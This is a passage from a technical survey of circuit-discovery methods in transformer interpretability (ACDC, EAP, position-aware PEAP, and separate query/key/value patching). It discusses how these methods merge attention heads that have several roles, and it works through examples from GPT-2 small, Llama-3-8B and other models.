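Most later tools made the search faster or more accurate but kept the same graph. *PAHQ* (2025) speeds up ACDC by running parts of it at lower numerical precision. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on graphs of heads and MLPs in 2026. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reached first place on the MIB leaderboard using edges between heads, MLPs and the input. *S^3martCirc* (2026) also gives each node one of two general roles. It classes S-inhibition heads as "passthrough" nodes, which move information along, and name movers as "functional" nodes, which transform it. A head that moved information along in some contexts and transformed it in others would still get a single class.

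Some tools offer finer nodes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, can score a head as a whole or score each of its output channels (the individual numbers in its output vector). *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that heads often mix unrelated functions, and it prunes whole blocks, heads and individual channels in one procedure. Channels separate two roles only if the roles use different channels, and a role may instead lie along a direction that mixes many of them.

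At the other extreme is a search that uses only heads and has no edges. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for a minimal set of heads in Gemma-9B, a language model from Google, such that any $K$ of them would restore a chosen share of the performance lost by removing the whole set. They used $K = 10$ and a share of 25%. The search goes like this:

1. Remove all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time, and select the quarter of layers that matter most. Their heads are the candidates.
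2. Remove all the candidates, then add back a random half of them. Do this ten times and find the worst-performing half.
3. If that half falls short of the target, discard its heads. If it reaches the target, switch to subsets half as large.
4. Stop when the worst sampled set of ten heads reaches the target.

Performance here means how accurately a simple classifier can tell right examples from wrong ones, using at most five dimensions of the model's final layer. For checking sums, accuracy was 0.99 with all heads and 0.55 without the most important layers, so the target was about $0.55 + 0.25 \times 0.44 = 0.66$. Guessing would give 0.50, so a set of heads can count as "sufficient" and still do the task badly.

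Chowdhary and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of three tasks, which were judging grammar, checking sums and checking word problems. For grammar and sums, a few heads were selected in nearly every trial, but the other selected heads varied. They suggest that each task may have several circuits that work equally well. That could be right, since models often have redundant heads, but a search that samples ten random subsets per round would vary between trials even if each task had only one circuit.

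When the researchers included weaker heads, the sets of heads for grammar and sums overlapped by about 20%. They interpret this overlap as the model reusing components. A shared head might do one general job for both tasks or a separate job for each. The search can't distinguish these cases because it adds each head back whole, at every position.

### Scoring against hand-made circuits

Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC mainly by whether it recovered circuits that people had already found. They treated this as a classification problem in which the algorithm should keep the edges in the reference circuit and delete the rest. Varying the threshold gives a curve of true positives against false positives, which is summarised by the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Syed and colleagues scored EAP in the same way.

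This measures agreement about which parts are involved, so an algorithm gets full credit for finding head 10.7 in the IOI circuit whether that head moves names or suppresses copies. It gets no credit for detecting that a head has two roles, because the reference has only one node for the head's output. If the reference and the algorithm both merge the same two roles, that counts as a success.

The labels also affect the score indirectly. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit mostly as classes of heads, but ACDC needed individual edges, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next wherever the original diagram had an arrow. The resulting reference has 1,041 edges and assumes that heads with the same label have the same connections. If that assumption is wrong for some edge, an algorithm that correctly leaves out that edge loses points. The conversion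 also dropped the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified.

Conmy et al. and Syed et al. both warn that human-made circuits are imperfect. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested several of them on new prompts, replacing the values of all edges outside the circuit with values from different prompts. The IOI circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time. A 24-edge version of the docstring circuit did so only 34% of the time, and ACDC circuits of the same size averaged 36%. High overlap with that docstring circuit is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found how the model does the task.

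Overlap can also be high when a circuit doesn't work. PAHQ cites earlier work by Hanna in which circuits shared 90% of their nodes with a human-made one but had a faithfulness of 51% or even 0%, because a few crucial parts were missing. Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness directly, which doesn't require a human-made reference but has its own errors. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large ACDC circuits and found that in 21% of pairs, the circuit with better KL-based faithfulness matched the model's answers less often than the other. The difference in those pairs was usually small, averaging 0.9 percentage points.

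Testing methods on a model whose circuit is known in advance removes the human error. *MIB* includes a model trained to carry out the IOI task through a specified circuit, and scores methods on the edges they recover. The best version of EAP-IG reached 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. This is a fairer test of the search, but it still measures only how well methods find which components are connected. To test for the problem with head 1.4, researchers would have to build in a head with two known roles and give credit only to methods that separate them.

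### Heads that work against the answer

ACDC often misses heads that lower the score of the right answer, such as the negative name movers. This is unavoidable when it optimises the logit difference, because deleting an edge from a negative name mover raises that difference and so counts as an improvement. Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which ACDC kept these heads.

KL divergence registers changes in either direction, but the negative heads still survived only at very low thresholds. On IOI prompts, they were missing at a threshold of 0.0575. At about 0.004, the circuit had 443 edges and included the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues call many of these extra heads extraneous. Some may be, but the scoring would also count any head the original researchers had overlooked as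 a false alarm.

EAP handles strong negative effects better because it ranks edges by absolute score, so it can keep edges with large scores of either sign. In the IOI task, edges from name movers had mostly negative scores, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from negative name movers had mostly positive scores.

A more recent refinement may bring the problem back in another form. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe an entry by Nikankin and colleagues, who filtered out edges whose EAP-IG scores were positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. The resulting circuits matched the full model's behaviour especially closely. Arad and colleagues suggest that the filter may suppress components with strong but inconsistent effects. Head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B could be one of them, since its effect changes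 sign with the type of answer, and the filter would remove heads like it along with noise.

### Sensitivity to the corruption and the metric

ACDC's results also depend heavily on what replaces a deleted edge and on what the algorithm measures. Conmy and colleagues repeated their tests with different settings and got these AUCs for recovering edges:

| Task | Corrupted prompts, KL divergence | Zeros, KL divergence | Corrupted prompts, the task's own metric |
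|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Corrupted prompts with KL divergence worked best on all three tasks, but zeros worked better on two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros, but with corrupted prompts it scored 0.20 on the transformer that reverses lists and 0.68 on the one that computes proportions. An analyst who didn't already know the right circuit couldn't have told which setting to trust.

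The problem that hid head 0.4 in the docstring model also appeared in the compiled models. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted prompts, because otherwise ACDC deleted every component that used only positions.

Even with fixed settings, a new sample of prompts can change the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC 75 times on five Pythia models, on a task where the model continues a repeated sequence of tokens. They varied how common the tokens were and ran each condition three times. The circuits differed between conditions and between repeats of the same condition, but circuits from one condition generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

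One recommendation is to run the extraction several times and keep the edges that most runs select. This makes the list of edges more stable, but a head with two roles would still appear as a single node in every run. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models process common and rare tokens differently. They limit that conclusion to connections between whole components because they did not test token positions or features inside a head.

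## Splitting a head by token position

The simplest way to stop a circuit from merging a head's roles is to give the head a separate node, with its own edges, at each token position. Head 1.4 in the docstring model would then have one node at the comma, where it copies the previous name, and another at the final "param", where it does induction.

### Head–position nodes in manual and automated work

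Researchers who trace circuits by hand have often worked this way. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues treated each pair of a head and a position as a node, so their circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's heads but only 1.1% of its nodes. These figures are consistent with a circuit that includes each head at just one position in prompts of about 16 tokens. For example, the circuit includes the name movers only at the final "to" and leaves out whatever they do at other positions.

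Automated tools mostly stopped splitting heads by token position, partly for speed and partly because prompts differ in length. The seventh token may be a verb in one prompt and a name in another, so averaging scores for "position 7" would mix tokens with different roles. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing five tokens that every template contains, such as the second mention of the subject, and combining results only for those.

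When prompts do line up, even ACDC can use positions. In the pronoun experiment that Conmy and colleagues describe ("So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't"), the circuit showed the route that the information takes:

1. At the name, head 0.4 and the first MLP process the name.
2. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name and bring the result to "is", where the MLP in layer 7 has more incoming edges than any other node.
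3. At the end of the sentence, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and promote the right pronoun.

A circuit with pooled positions could contain all the same parts, but it would not show that the information passes through "is", a word that has no gender. The researchers checked the attention patterns in normal runs of the model and found that the heads did attend to these tokens.

Specifying token positions doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful. The manual IOI and docstring circuits both specify positions, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tested them more precisely and found both to be much less faithful than reported.

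### Two errors from summing over positions

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured what automated tools lose by summing an edge's scores over positions. They describe two errors, which they illustrate with small invented examples:

| Example | Edge | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
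| | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Overestimation | A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| | C | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In both examples, edge A has the largest score at any single position but ranks last after summing over positions. In the first example, its two large effects cancel. In the second, edges B and C have moderate effects at both positions, which add up to more than A's total.

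To find out how often this happens in a real model, they scored the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts with edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $g_{x,p}(e)$ be the score of edge $e$ at position $p$ of prompt $x$. They combined the scores in three ways:

$$S_{\text{abs}}(e) = \sum_x \sum_p |g_{x,p}(e)|, \qquad S_{\text{signed}}(e) = \sum_x \Big| \sum_p g_{x,p}(e) \Big|, \qquad S_{\text{max}}(e) = \sum_x \max_p |g_{x,p}(e)|$$

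Positive and negative scores can cancel within a prompt in $S_{\text{signed}}$ but not in $S_{\text{abs}}$, so comparing these two rankings measures cancellation. Comparing $S_{\text{abs}}$ with $S_{\text{max}}$ measures overestimation, because $S_{\text{max}}$ counts only the strongest position. The control ranks the edges by the same method on three different subsets of the prompts, which shows how much a ranking varies with the data alone.

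| Edges compared | Changed by cancellation | Control | Changed by overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Both effects are several times larger than in the controls, and they are largest among the top edges, which are most likely to end up in a circuit. The order of the top edges also changes. For the top 1%, the rank correlation between the two methods is 0.76 for cancellation and 0.77 for overestimation, compared with more than 0.98 in the controls. Summing over positions therefore distorts the ranking, but doesn't make it useless, since more than four fifths of the top 1% stay the same.

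Whether these are errors depends on what the analyst wants to know. The signed sum is a reasonable estimate of the effect of corrupting the edge at every position at once. If effects of +100 and −100 cancel, corrupting the whole edge will leave the logit difference about where it was, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the edge does nothing. Calling "overestimation" an error is even more debatable, because several moderate effects can matter more in total than one larger effect. But an analyst looking for separate roles learns more from a strong effect at one position than from the total, because the strong effect shows where to look.

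### Scoring edges between positions

Haklay and colleagues extended EAP into position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) to score positions separately. Their graph has a separate node for each head and each MLP at every token position. If two components are at the same position, PEAP scores the edge between them the same way EAP does.

This doesn't work for edges that cross from one position to another. Only attention moves information between positions, so PEAP has to estimate how a change at position $j$ reaches position $i$ through a head. To do this, it recomputes the head's output at $i$ with one vector replaced by its corrupted value, marked here with a star.

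**Value.** Swapping the value at $j$ leaves the attention pattern alone. In the notation of the background section, the output changes by

$$h_i^* - h_i = A_{ij}\, W_O\,(v_j^* - v_j).$$

A corrupted value therefore has little effect if the head barely attends to $j$.

**Key.** Swapping the key at $j$ changes one attention score, the one between $i$ and $j$. The change in that score is

$$\delta = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j^* - k_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

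**Query.** PEAP swaps the query at $i$ only where it meets the key at $j$, so again one score changes:

$$\delta = \frac{(q_i^* - q_i) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

This gives the query a separate edge for each position the head can read from, unlike swapping the whole query at once.

For keys and queries, the softmax then turns the changed score into a new attention weight. The weights on all other positions grow or shrink in proportion, and the formula for the output simplifies to

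$$A_{ij}^* = \frac{A_{ij}\, e^{\delta}}{1 - A_{ij} + A_{ij}\, e^{\delta}}, \qquad h_i^* - h_i = (A_{ij}^* - A_{ij})\, W_O\,(v_j - \bar v),$$

where $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of the values at the other positions. In other words, the head swaps some of what it was copying from $j$ for a blend of everything else it attends to, or the reverse.

In all three cases, the last step is to multiply the change in output by the gradient of the measure $L$:

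$$\Delta L \approx (h_i^* - h_i)^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

Only this last step is an approximation. PEAP computes the effect on the head's own output exactly, which matters because the softmax is far from linear. Suppose a head gives a token 0.8 of its attention, and corrupting that token's key lowers its score by 2. The new weight is 0.35, whereas a linear estimate from the softmax's slope would give 0.48. PEAP does approximate the rest of the model's response as linear, as EAP does.

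Haklay and colleagues then build the circuit with a greedy search adapted from Hanna and colleagues:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output at the final position.
2. Among the edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the largest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
3. Repeat until the circuit has the desired number of edges.
4. Remove any node that has no path back to the model's input.

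Simply keeping the highest-scoring edges could leave fragments that don't connect the input to the output.

Splitting heads by position makes the graph much larger. On IOI prompts, GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges when positions are separate, compared with roughly 32,000 when they are pooled. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has about 26 million with separate positions. EAP-style scoring makes it feasible to analyze graphs of this size, but long prompts are harder because the number of cross-position edges grows with the square of the prompt length. In GPT-2 small, a 1,000-token prompt would have about 216 million of them.

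### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Scores from one prompt are noisy, so the analyst needs to average over many prompts, and this brings back the problem of alignment. Haklay and colleagues solve it with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that covers every prompt in the dataset. For IOI prompts, the schema they wrote by hand has nine spans. It divides the example sentence and a longer, invented prompt like this:

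| Span | Example sentence | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | While |
| IO | Mary | Anna |
| and | and | and |
| S1 | John | Paul |
| S1+1 | went | were |
| action1 | to the store, | working late at the office, |
| S2 | John | Paul |
| action2 | gave a drink | handed a note |
| to | to | to |

The longer prompt has more tokens in "action1", but it still has one span with that label in the same place. The method treats each span as a single position in an abstract graph. An edge in this graph, such as one from a head at "S2" to a head at "to", stands for all the matching edges between tokens of those spans. Its score is their sum, averaged over the prompts in the dataset $D$:

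$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $f_x(e)$ is the set of edges in prompt $x$ that $e$ stands for. To test a finished circuit on a prompt, the researchers convert each abstract edge back into its token-level edges and ablate everything else.

Using spans is a compromise, because effects summed within a span can cancel, which PEAP is meant to avoid. If a head has opposite effects at "the" and "store", the score for "action1" may hide both. The average over prompts also keeps the signs, so an edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the rest can disappear too. The choice of spans sets how finely the method splits each head, and a schema with one span for the whole prompt would bring back a circuit with pooled positions.

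Writing a schema by hand takes work and some knowledge of how the model does the task, so Haklay and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them:

1. Claude sees three groups of five prompts and writes a schema for each group.
2. It then sees all 15 prompts with the three candidates, and combines them into one schema.
3. It applies the schema to each of the 15 prompts. A program checks that the spans are in order and that every token belongs to exactly one span. If not, Claude gets an explanation of the mistake and tries again, up to three times.
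4. If at least 20% of the prompts still fail, the process starts over. Otherwise Claude applies the schema to the whole dataset.

Claude knows nothing at this stage about which tokens matter to the model under study. A second version of the procedure therefore adds a mask that marks the important ones. The importance of token $t$ is

$$s(t) = \lVert \mathbf{e}_t \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} L \rVert,$$

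where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the token's input vector, so a token scores highly if small changes to its vector would affect the result. After a softmax over the prompt, the mask marks each token whose share is above average. The instructions ask Claude to give a token its own span if the mask marks it in many prompts.

The procedure doesn't work every time. Haklay and colleagues ran it three times for each combination of task, model and method, and used the run with the most valid prompts. In those selected runs, at least 92% of prompts passed the automatic check, and a person applying the same schema agreed with 82% to 100% of Claude's span labels. In the worst run overall, 48% of prompts passed.

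### Results on three tasks

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the task's measure divided by the full model's score. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same token. They prefer hard faithfulness because it concerns the model's actual output.

They tested Greater-Than only on GPT-2 small. Llama-3-8B splits a year into three digits and then one, which doesn't fit the format of the prompts, and it got none of the prompts right. They tested IOI on both models, using for each model only the prompts that model answered correctly.

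The third task uses Winobias, a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. In a typical prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to complete a sentence about who "she" is. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B answered "nurse" on 65% of prompts like this. The researchers kept only the prompts with biased answers, to find the parts of the model that produce the bias. They used an average over prompts with both genders and with both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers in place of a single corrupted prompt, because any one swap would have isolated only part of the circuit.

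On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits with pooled positions. For Greater-Than, the reduction was orders of magnitude. Part of the reduction is automatic, because a pooled circuit must include an edge at every position or at none. In a 12-token prompt, it keeps the edge at all 12 positions even if the model needs it at only one. This can explain a factor of about 12, but not several orders of magnitude.

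The choice of schema made a difference, though usually a smaller one than using positions at all:

| Task and model | Claude's schemas compared with the human one |
|---|---|
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | With the mask, no significant difference. Without it, worse for small circuits and better for large ones |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Close to the human schema |
| IOI, Llama-3-8B | Slightly better in the main run, but no clear difference over all three runs |
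| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | Comparable with the mask, worse without it |

The Greater-Than result comes from how the schemas split the year. In "The war lasted from the year 1645 to the year 16", the model has to compare the next two digits with "45". The human schema and the mask-based schema both put "16" and "45" in separate spans, while the schema without the mask put the whole year in one span.

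On Winobias, small circuits tended to favour the correct answer, even though the full model gave the biased one on every prompt in the set. As the circuits grew, they became biased like the full model. The effect was stronger when the circuits distinguished positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components affect both answers, but they did not examine individual components.

The experiments show that small circuits with heads split by position reproduce the model's behaviour well. The main gap in the evidence is that the experiments don't measure whether these circuits separate the roles of a head. Running PEAP on the docstring task would test this directly, because researchers already know the two roles of head 1.4 there, but the paper does not include that task.

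### Other position-aware methods

Three automated methods from 2024 could use positions before PEAP, and Haklay and colleagues discuss them in an appendix to the published version of their paper. AtP\*, a variant of attribution patching, scores components at each position, but its developers tested it only on prompts that line up exactly and didn't use it to build circuits. The other two methods build circuits out of learned features. One needs prompts that line up, and the other was evaluated on only a few examples.

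Several later papers keep whole components as nodes. *Query Circuits* (2025) follows earlier work in defining each node as an attention head or an MLP, and Bayat Makou and colleagues also pool token positions in their circuits. Spectral Circuit Analysis, a method from *Beyond Patching* (2026), finds patterns that the model's gradients share across paraphrases of a prompt and outputs a ranked list of heads and MLP matrices. A head with different roles at different positions would appear only once in that list.

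### Roles that positions can't separate

A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt. Even IOI prompts don't all meet this requirement, because the indirect object comes before the subject in some ("When Mary and John") and after it in others ("When John and Mary"). Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two datasets with two schemas. A single schema could cover both if it put the two names in one span, but that would mix signals that must stay separate in an IOI circuit. Ordinary text varies much more than IOI prompts do, so the method suits sets of similar prompts better than a broad sample of a model's training data.

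We also have no correct schema to check against. Haklay and colleagues sensibly judge schemas by the circuits they lead to, but a schema that gives a small, faithful circuit may still combine two roles in one span. Haklay and colleagues also point out that a schema designed around GPT-2 small may not suit a larger model that does the task differently.

Splitting by position can also split a single role across several nodes. A previous-token head does the same job at every token, but a position-aware circuit may show it as a dozen nodes. Two nodes for one head therefore suggest two roles but don't prove them. In the docstring study, the researchers needed the six-token prompts to confirm that head 1.4 has two roles.

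The more serious limit is that a head can have two roles at the same position. Head 1.4 seemed to switch from previous-token attention to induction at a comma when an equals sign came just before it, as in a list with default values. If only some arguments in a dataset have default values, a node for "head 1.4 at the comma" would cover both behaviours. Head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B has a similar problem, because its effect changes sign with the type of answer and the model gives every type of answer at the end of the prompt. A node for the final position would average these effects, just as a whole-head node does.

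Dividing the prompts can help here. An analyst who suspects that default values matter could find one circuit for prompts with them and another for prompts without. The two IOI datasets already allow a similar comparison between word orders. For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 seems to inhibit the wrong name in one word order and boost the right one in the other, both times at the final "to". But the analyst has to suspect the difference before dividing the prompts, and dividing them can't separate two jobs that a head does at the same token of the same prompt.

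## Patching queries, keys and values separately

Even at a single token, an analyst can test where a head attends separately from what it copies. ACDC's graphs have separate nodes for the query, key and value. An analyst patching by hand can also patch the three separately to see whether information affects where the head attends or passes through the head to later layers.

### The procedure

The analyst needs a clean prompt, a matched corrupted prompt of the same length, and a head that matters at some position $i$.

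1. Run both prompts and store the head's queries, keys and values.
2. Run the clean prompt again with only the query at $i$ replaced by its corrupted version. Recompute the attention scores, the softmax and the head's output at $i$, let the rest of the model run normally, and measure the logit difference.
3. Do the same with only the keys replaced, at every position the head can read from, and then with only the values replaced.
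4. Replace the query and keys together, which swaps the whole attention pattern at $i$. Then replace all three, which is the same as patching the head's output there.

In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so overwriting a key for one head changes it for the others too. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which four heads share each set. They recomputed one head's attention scores with the other prompt's keys and left the shared keys unchanged. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids the problem by patching only head outputs, but this doesn't separate the effects of queries, keys and values.

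### Why the three effects need not add up

A head's output is a sum of attention weights times values. If $A_j$ and $v_j$ are the clean weight and value for position $j$, and a star marks the corrupted versions, the total change (before $W_O$) is

$$\sum_j \left(A_j^* v_j^* - A_j v_j\right) = \underbrace{\sum_j (A_j^* - A_j)\, v_j}_{\text{pattern}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A_j\,(v_j^* - v_j)}_{\text{values}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (A_j^* - A_j)(v_j^* - v_j)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

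The interaction is zero only if the two changes don't affect each other. The pattern term doesn't split neatly into query and key effects either, because the score is a product, $q \cdot k$, and the softmax is nonlinear.

For example, suppose a head reads from only two tokens, "Mary" and "John", and its query and keys are single numbers. The query is 2, the key for "Mary" is 2 and the key for "John" is 0, so the scores are 4 and 0. The value at "Mary" adds 2 to the logit difference, and the value at "John" subtracts 2. In the corrupted prompt, the query and the key for "Mary" are both 1, and the two values are swapped.

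| Replaced | Score for "Mary" | Weight on "Mary" | Head's contribution | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.98 | 1.93 | – |
| Query | 2 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| Keys | 2 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| Values | 4 | 0.98 | −1.93 | 3.86 |
| Query and keys | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| All three | 1 | 0.73 | −0.92 | 2.85 |

The separate effects add up to about 4.7, but the whole-head effect is 2.85.

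The query and the keys each seem minor when patched alone because the softmax is nearly saturated. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For "John", whose weight starts at 0.018, that is a change of about 4. Either patch alone changes the score by 2 and barely changes the weights. Both patches together change the score by 3, and the fall of 1.00 is larger than the two separate falls combined.

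Swapping the values reverses the effect of moving attention away from "Mary". This move lowers the contribution by 1.00 with clean values but raises it by 1.00 with swapped values, because attention to "Mary" now favours the wrong name. For the same reason, replacing the values lowers the contribution by 3.86 under the clean attention pattern but only 1.85 under the corrupted one. An analyst who reports a value effect should therefore say which attention pattern the head was using.

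*AtP\** (2024) found that ordinary attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, badly underestimates the effects of many queries and keys. In the example, the gradient estimate of the query effect is 0.14, about a third of the true 0.40. The paper's method, also called AtP\*, corrects this in much the same way as PEAP.

### What each effect means

If replacing a head's queries or keys changes the model's output, the replaced information affects where the head attends. The query sets what counts as a match, and the keys set which earlier tokens match it. If replacing the values changes the output, the information is part of what the head copies.

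A tutorial for TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, applies part of this split to every head in GPT-2 small. It uses eight IOI prompts and changes only the second mention of the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 mattered through their values. Name mover 9.9, the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, and three earlier heads that detect the repetition mattered through their attention patterns. Unlike in the invented example, the pattern and value effects added up to roughly the whole-head effect. This makes sense because the interaction is zero when only the pattern or only the values change, and most of these heads depended on just one of them.

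Head 9.9 copied the name it attended to in both runs, even though patching its values had no effect. It reads the names at the start of the sentence, and GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so changing a later word can't alter the values there. The patch shows only that the difference between the prompts reached the head through its attention. To see a value effect, the experimenter would have to change the early names.

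### Composition between heads

When one head reads another's output, the effect depends on whether that output feeds into the second head's queries, keys or values. These cases are called Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Elhage and colleagues point out that V-composition is different in kind from the other two. If one head moves information from A to B and a second moves it from B to C, the pair acts like a single "virtual" head that moves it from A to C. Heads that compose through queries or keys can't be merged this way, because the first head changes where the second attends.

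The IOI circuit contains all three types:

| Earlier heads | Later heads | Input affected | What the information does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Induction | Keys at S1+1 | Lets the induction heads find the token that followed "John" |
| Duplicate-token and induction | S-inhibition | Values at S2 | Becomes what the S-inhibition heads copy to END |
| S-inhibition | Name mover | Queries at END | Steers attention away from the first "John" |

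Wang and colleagues used path patching to test all three inputs of the S-inhibition heads. The values mattered most, and no earlier head had a significant direct effect through the queries. For the name movers, they tested only the queries. They left out the values because the OV circuit of these heads seemed simply to copy, and the keys because the key of a name so early in the sentence was unlikely to hold much about the task. Both reasons are plausible, but they did not test them by patching.

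They also found that the S-inhibition heads add two signals to the name movers' queries. One identifies the repeated name, and a stronger one gives the position where it first appeared. To trace the position signal, they patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the patched outputs came from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the outputs came from sentences with a different name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% as much. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore pass along mostly position information.

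A name mover head uses the information about which name is repeated only to choose a name, and then writes that name to its output. Patching its whole output after changing the second "John" has a large effect, so without patching queries, keys and values separately, an analyst could easily conclude that the head carries the information about which name is repeated.

The same mistake is possible in much larger models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect on the chosen letter, mostly through the queries of later heads. According to the paper, this head collects the content of the right answer, and the later heads use that content to find the matching letter.

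### Prompts that identify the information

Effect sizes leave the analyst to work out what a patch has moved. Gandikota and colleagues designed prompts where the answer itself reveals this. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. Each image is a strip of four panels, with a shape and a letter in each, and the question asks, for example, which letter is inside the star. A second run uses a different image and asks about a different shape. The researchers patched heads at the word for the shape, taking values from the second run:

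| Taken from the second run | Answer in the first run | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The letter inside the second run's shape | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | The letter in the panel where the second image has the star | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys of 10 heads | The letter in the panel that answers the second question | 95.0% |
| Image values of 16 heads | Unchanged | 95.4% |

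In every row, the letter comes from the first run's image. The queries hold the request and the keys hold the layout, and together they determine which panel is selected. Changing the values, which the heads read from the panels, made almost no difference, so these "binding heads" pass on the panel's location rather than its letter.

A second group, the relay heads, carries this location to the colon where the model answers. Unlike in the first group, replacing these heads' values moved the answer to the other panel in 87.5% of cases, while replacing their queries or keys usually changed nothing. The relay heads therefore copy information that the first group works out by matching queries with keys.

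The query result is less clear-cut than the others. In 8.1% of cases, the model answered from the second run's location, as if the queries already contained that location. The binding heads span layers 15 to 21, so later heads can use the output of earlier ones. A query effect shows that the queries carry information that steers attention, but that information may be a description of what to look for, a location that earlier heads have already computed, or both.

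Which input holds the information can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of items and then asked for the vehicle. They replaced the final queries of 79 heads with queries from another prompt that asked for a fruit. In 86% of cases, the model then preferred the fruit in its own list. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time, so the keys hold what each item is.

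When the question came *before* the list, patching the queries had almost no effect. The model had apparently checked each item while reading the list and stored the result at that item. An analyst who tested only this order would miss the role of the queries.

### A head that matches rhymes and copies line breaks

The rhyme-matching head that Luger and colleagues describe differs from an ordinary induction head only in where it attends. A feature at "gleam" represents the sound at the end of the line. It interacts with a feature at the line break after "dream", which marks that line break as following an "ee" sound.

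On the output side, a feature for "the current token is a line break" leads to one for "say a line break". The fuzzy matching happens entirely in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit copies. The head sends information about a line break to later layers and uses sound only to find that line break. Replacing "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme could therefore change the head's output a lot, but this wouldn't show that the head sends information about sound. The evidence comes from feature attributions on one passage. It explains that case well, but the same division may or may not hold wherever the head is active.

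### QK attributions

The method behind this result, called QK attribution, takes the split a step further. Kamath and colleagues first use a sparse autoencoder to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant bias $\beta$ and an error $\varepsilon_i$ that the features don't capture:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + \beta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is how active feature $a$ is at position $i$, and $d_a$ is its direction. The attention score before the softmax is a product of the vectors at two positions, so it expands into a sum over pairs of features:

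$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b + \text{terms with } \beta \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the double sum pairs a query feature with a key feature. Listing the terms shows which query features matter and which key features they match, whereas patching the query shows only that something in it matters.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". One of the features that draw attention to the first "Sally" represents the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers suppressed this feature only on the key side of the relevant heads' QK circuits. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. This works like a key patch restricted to one feature, and it leaves the values unchanged.

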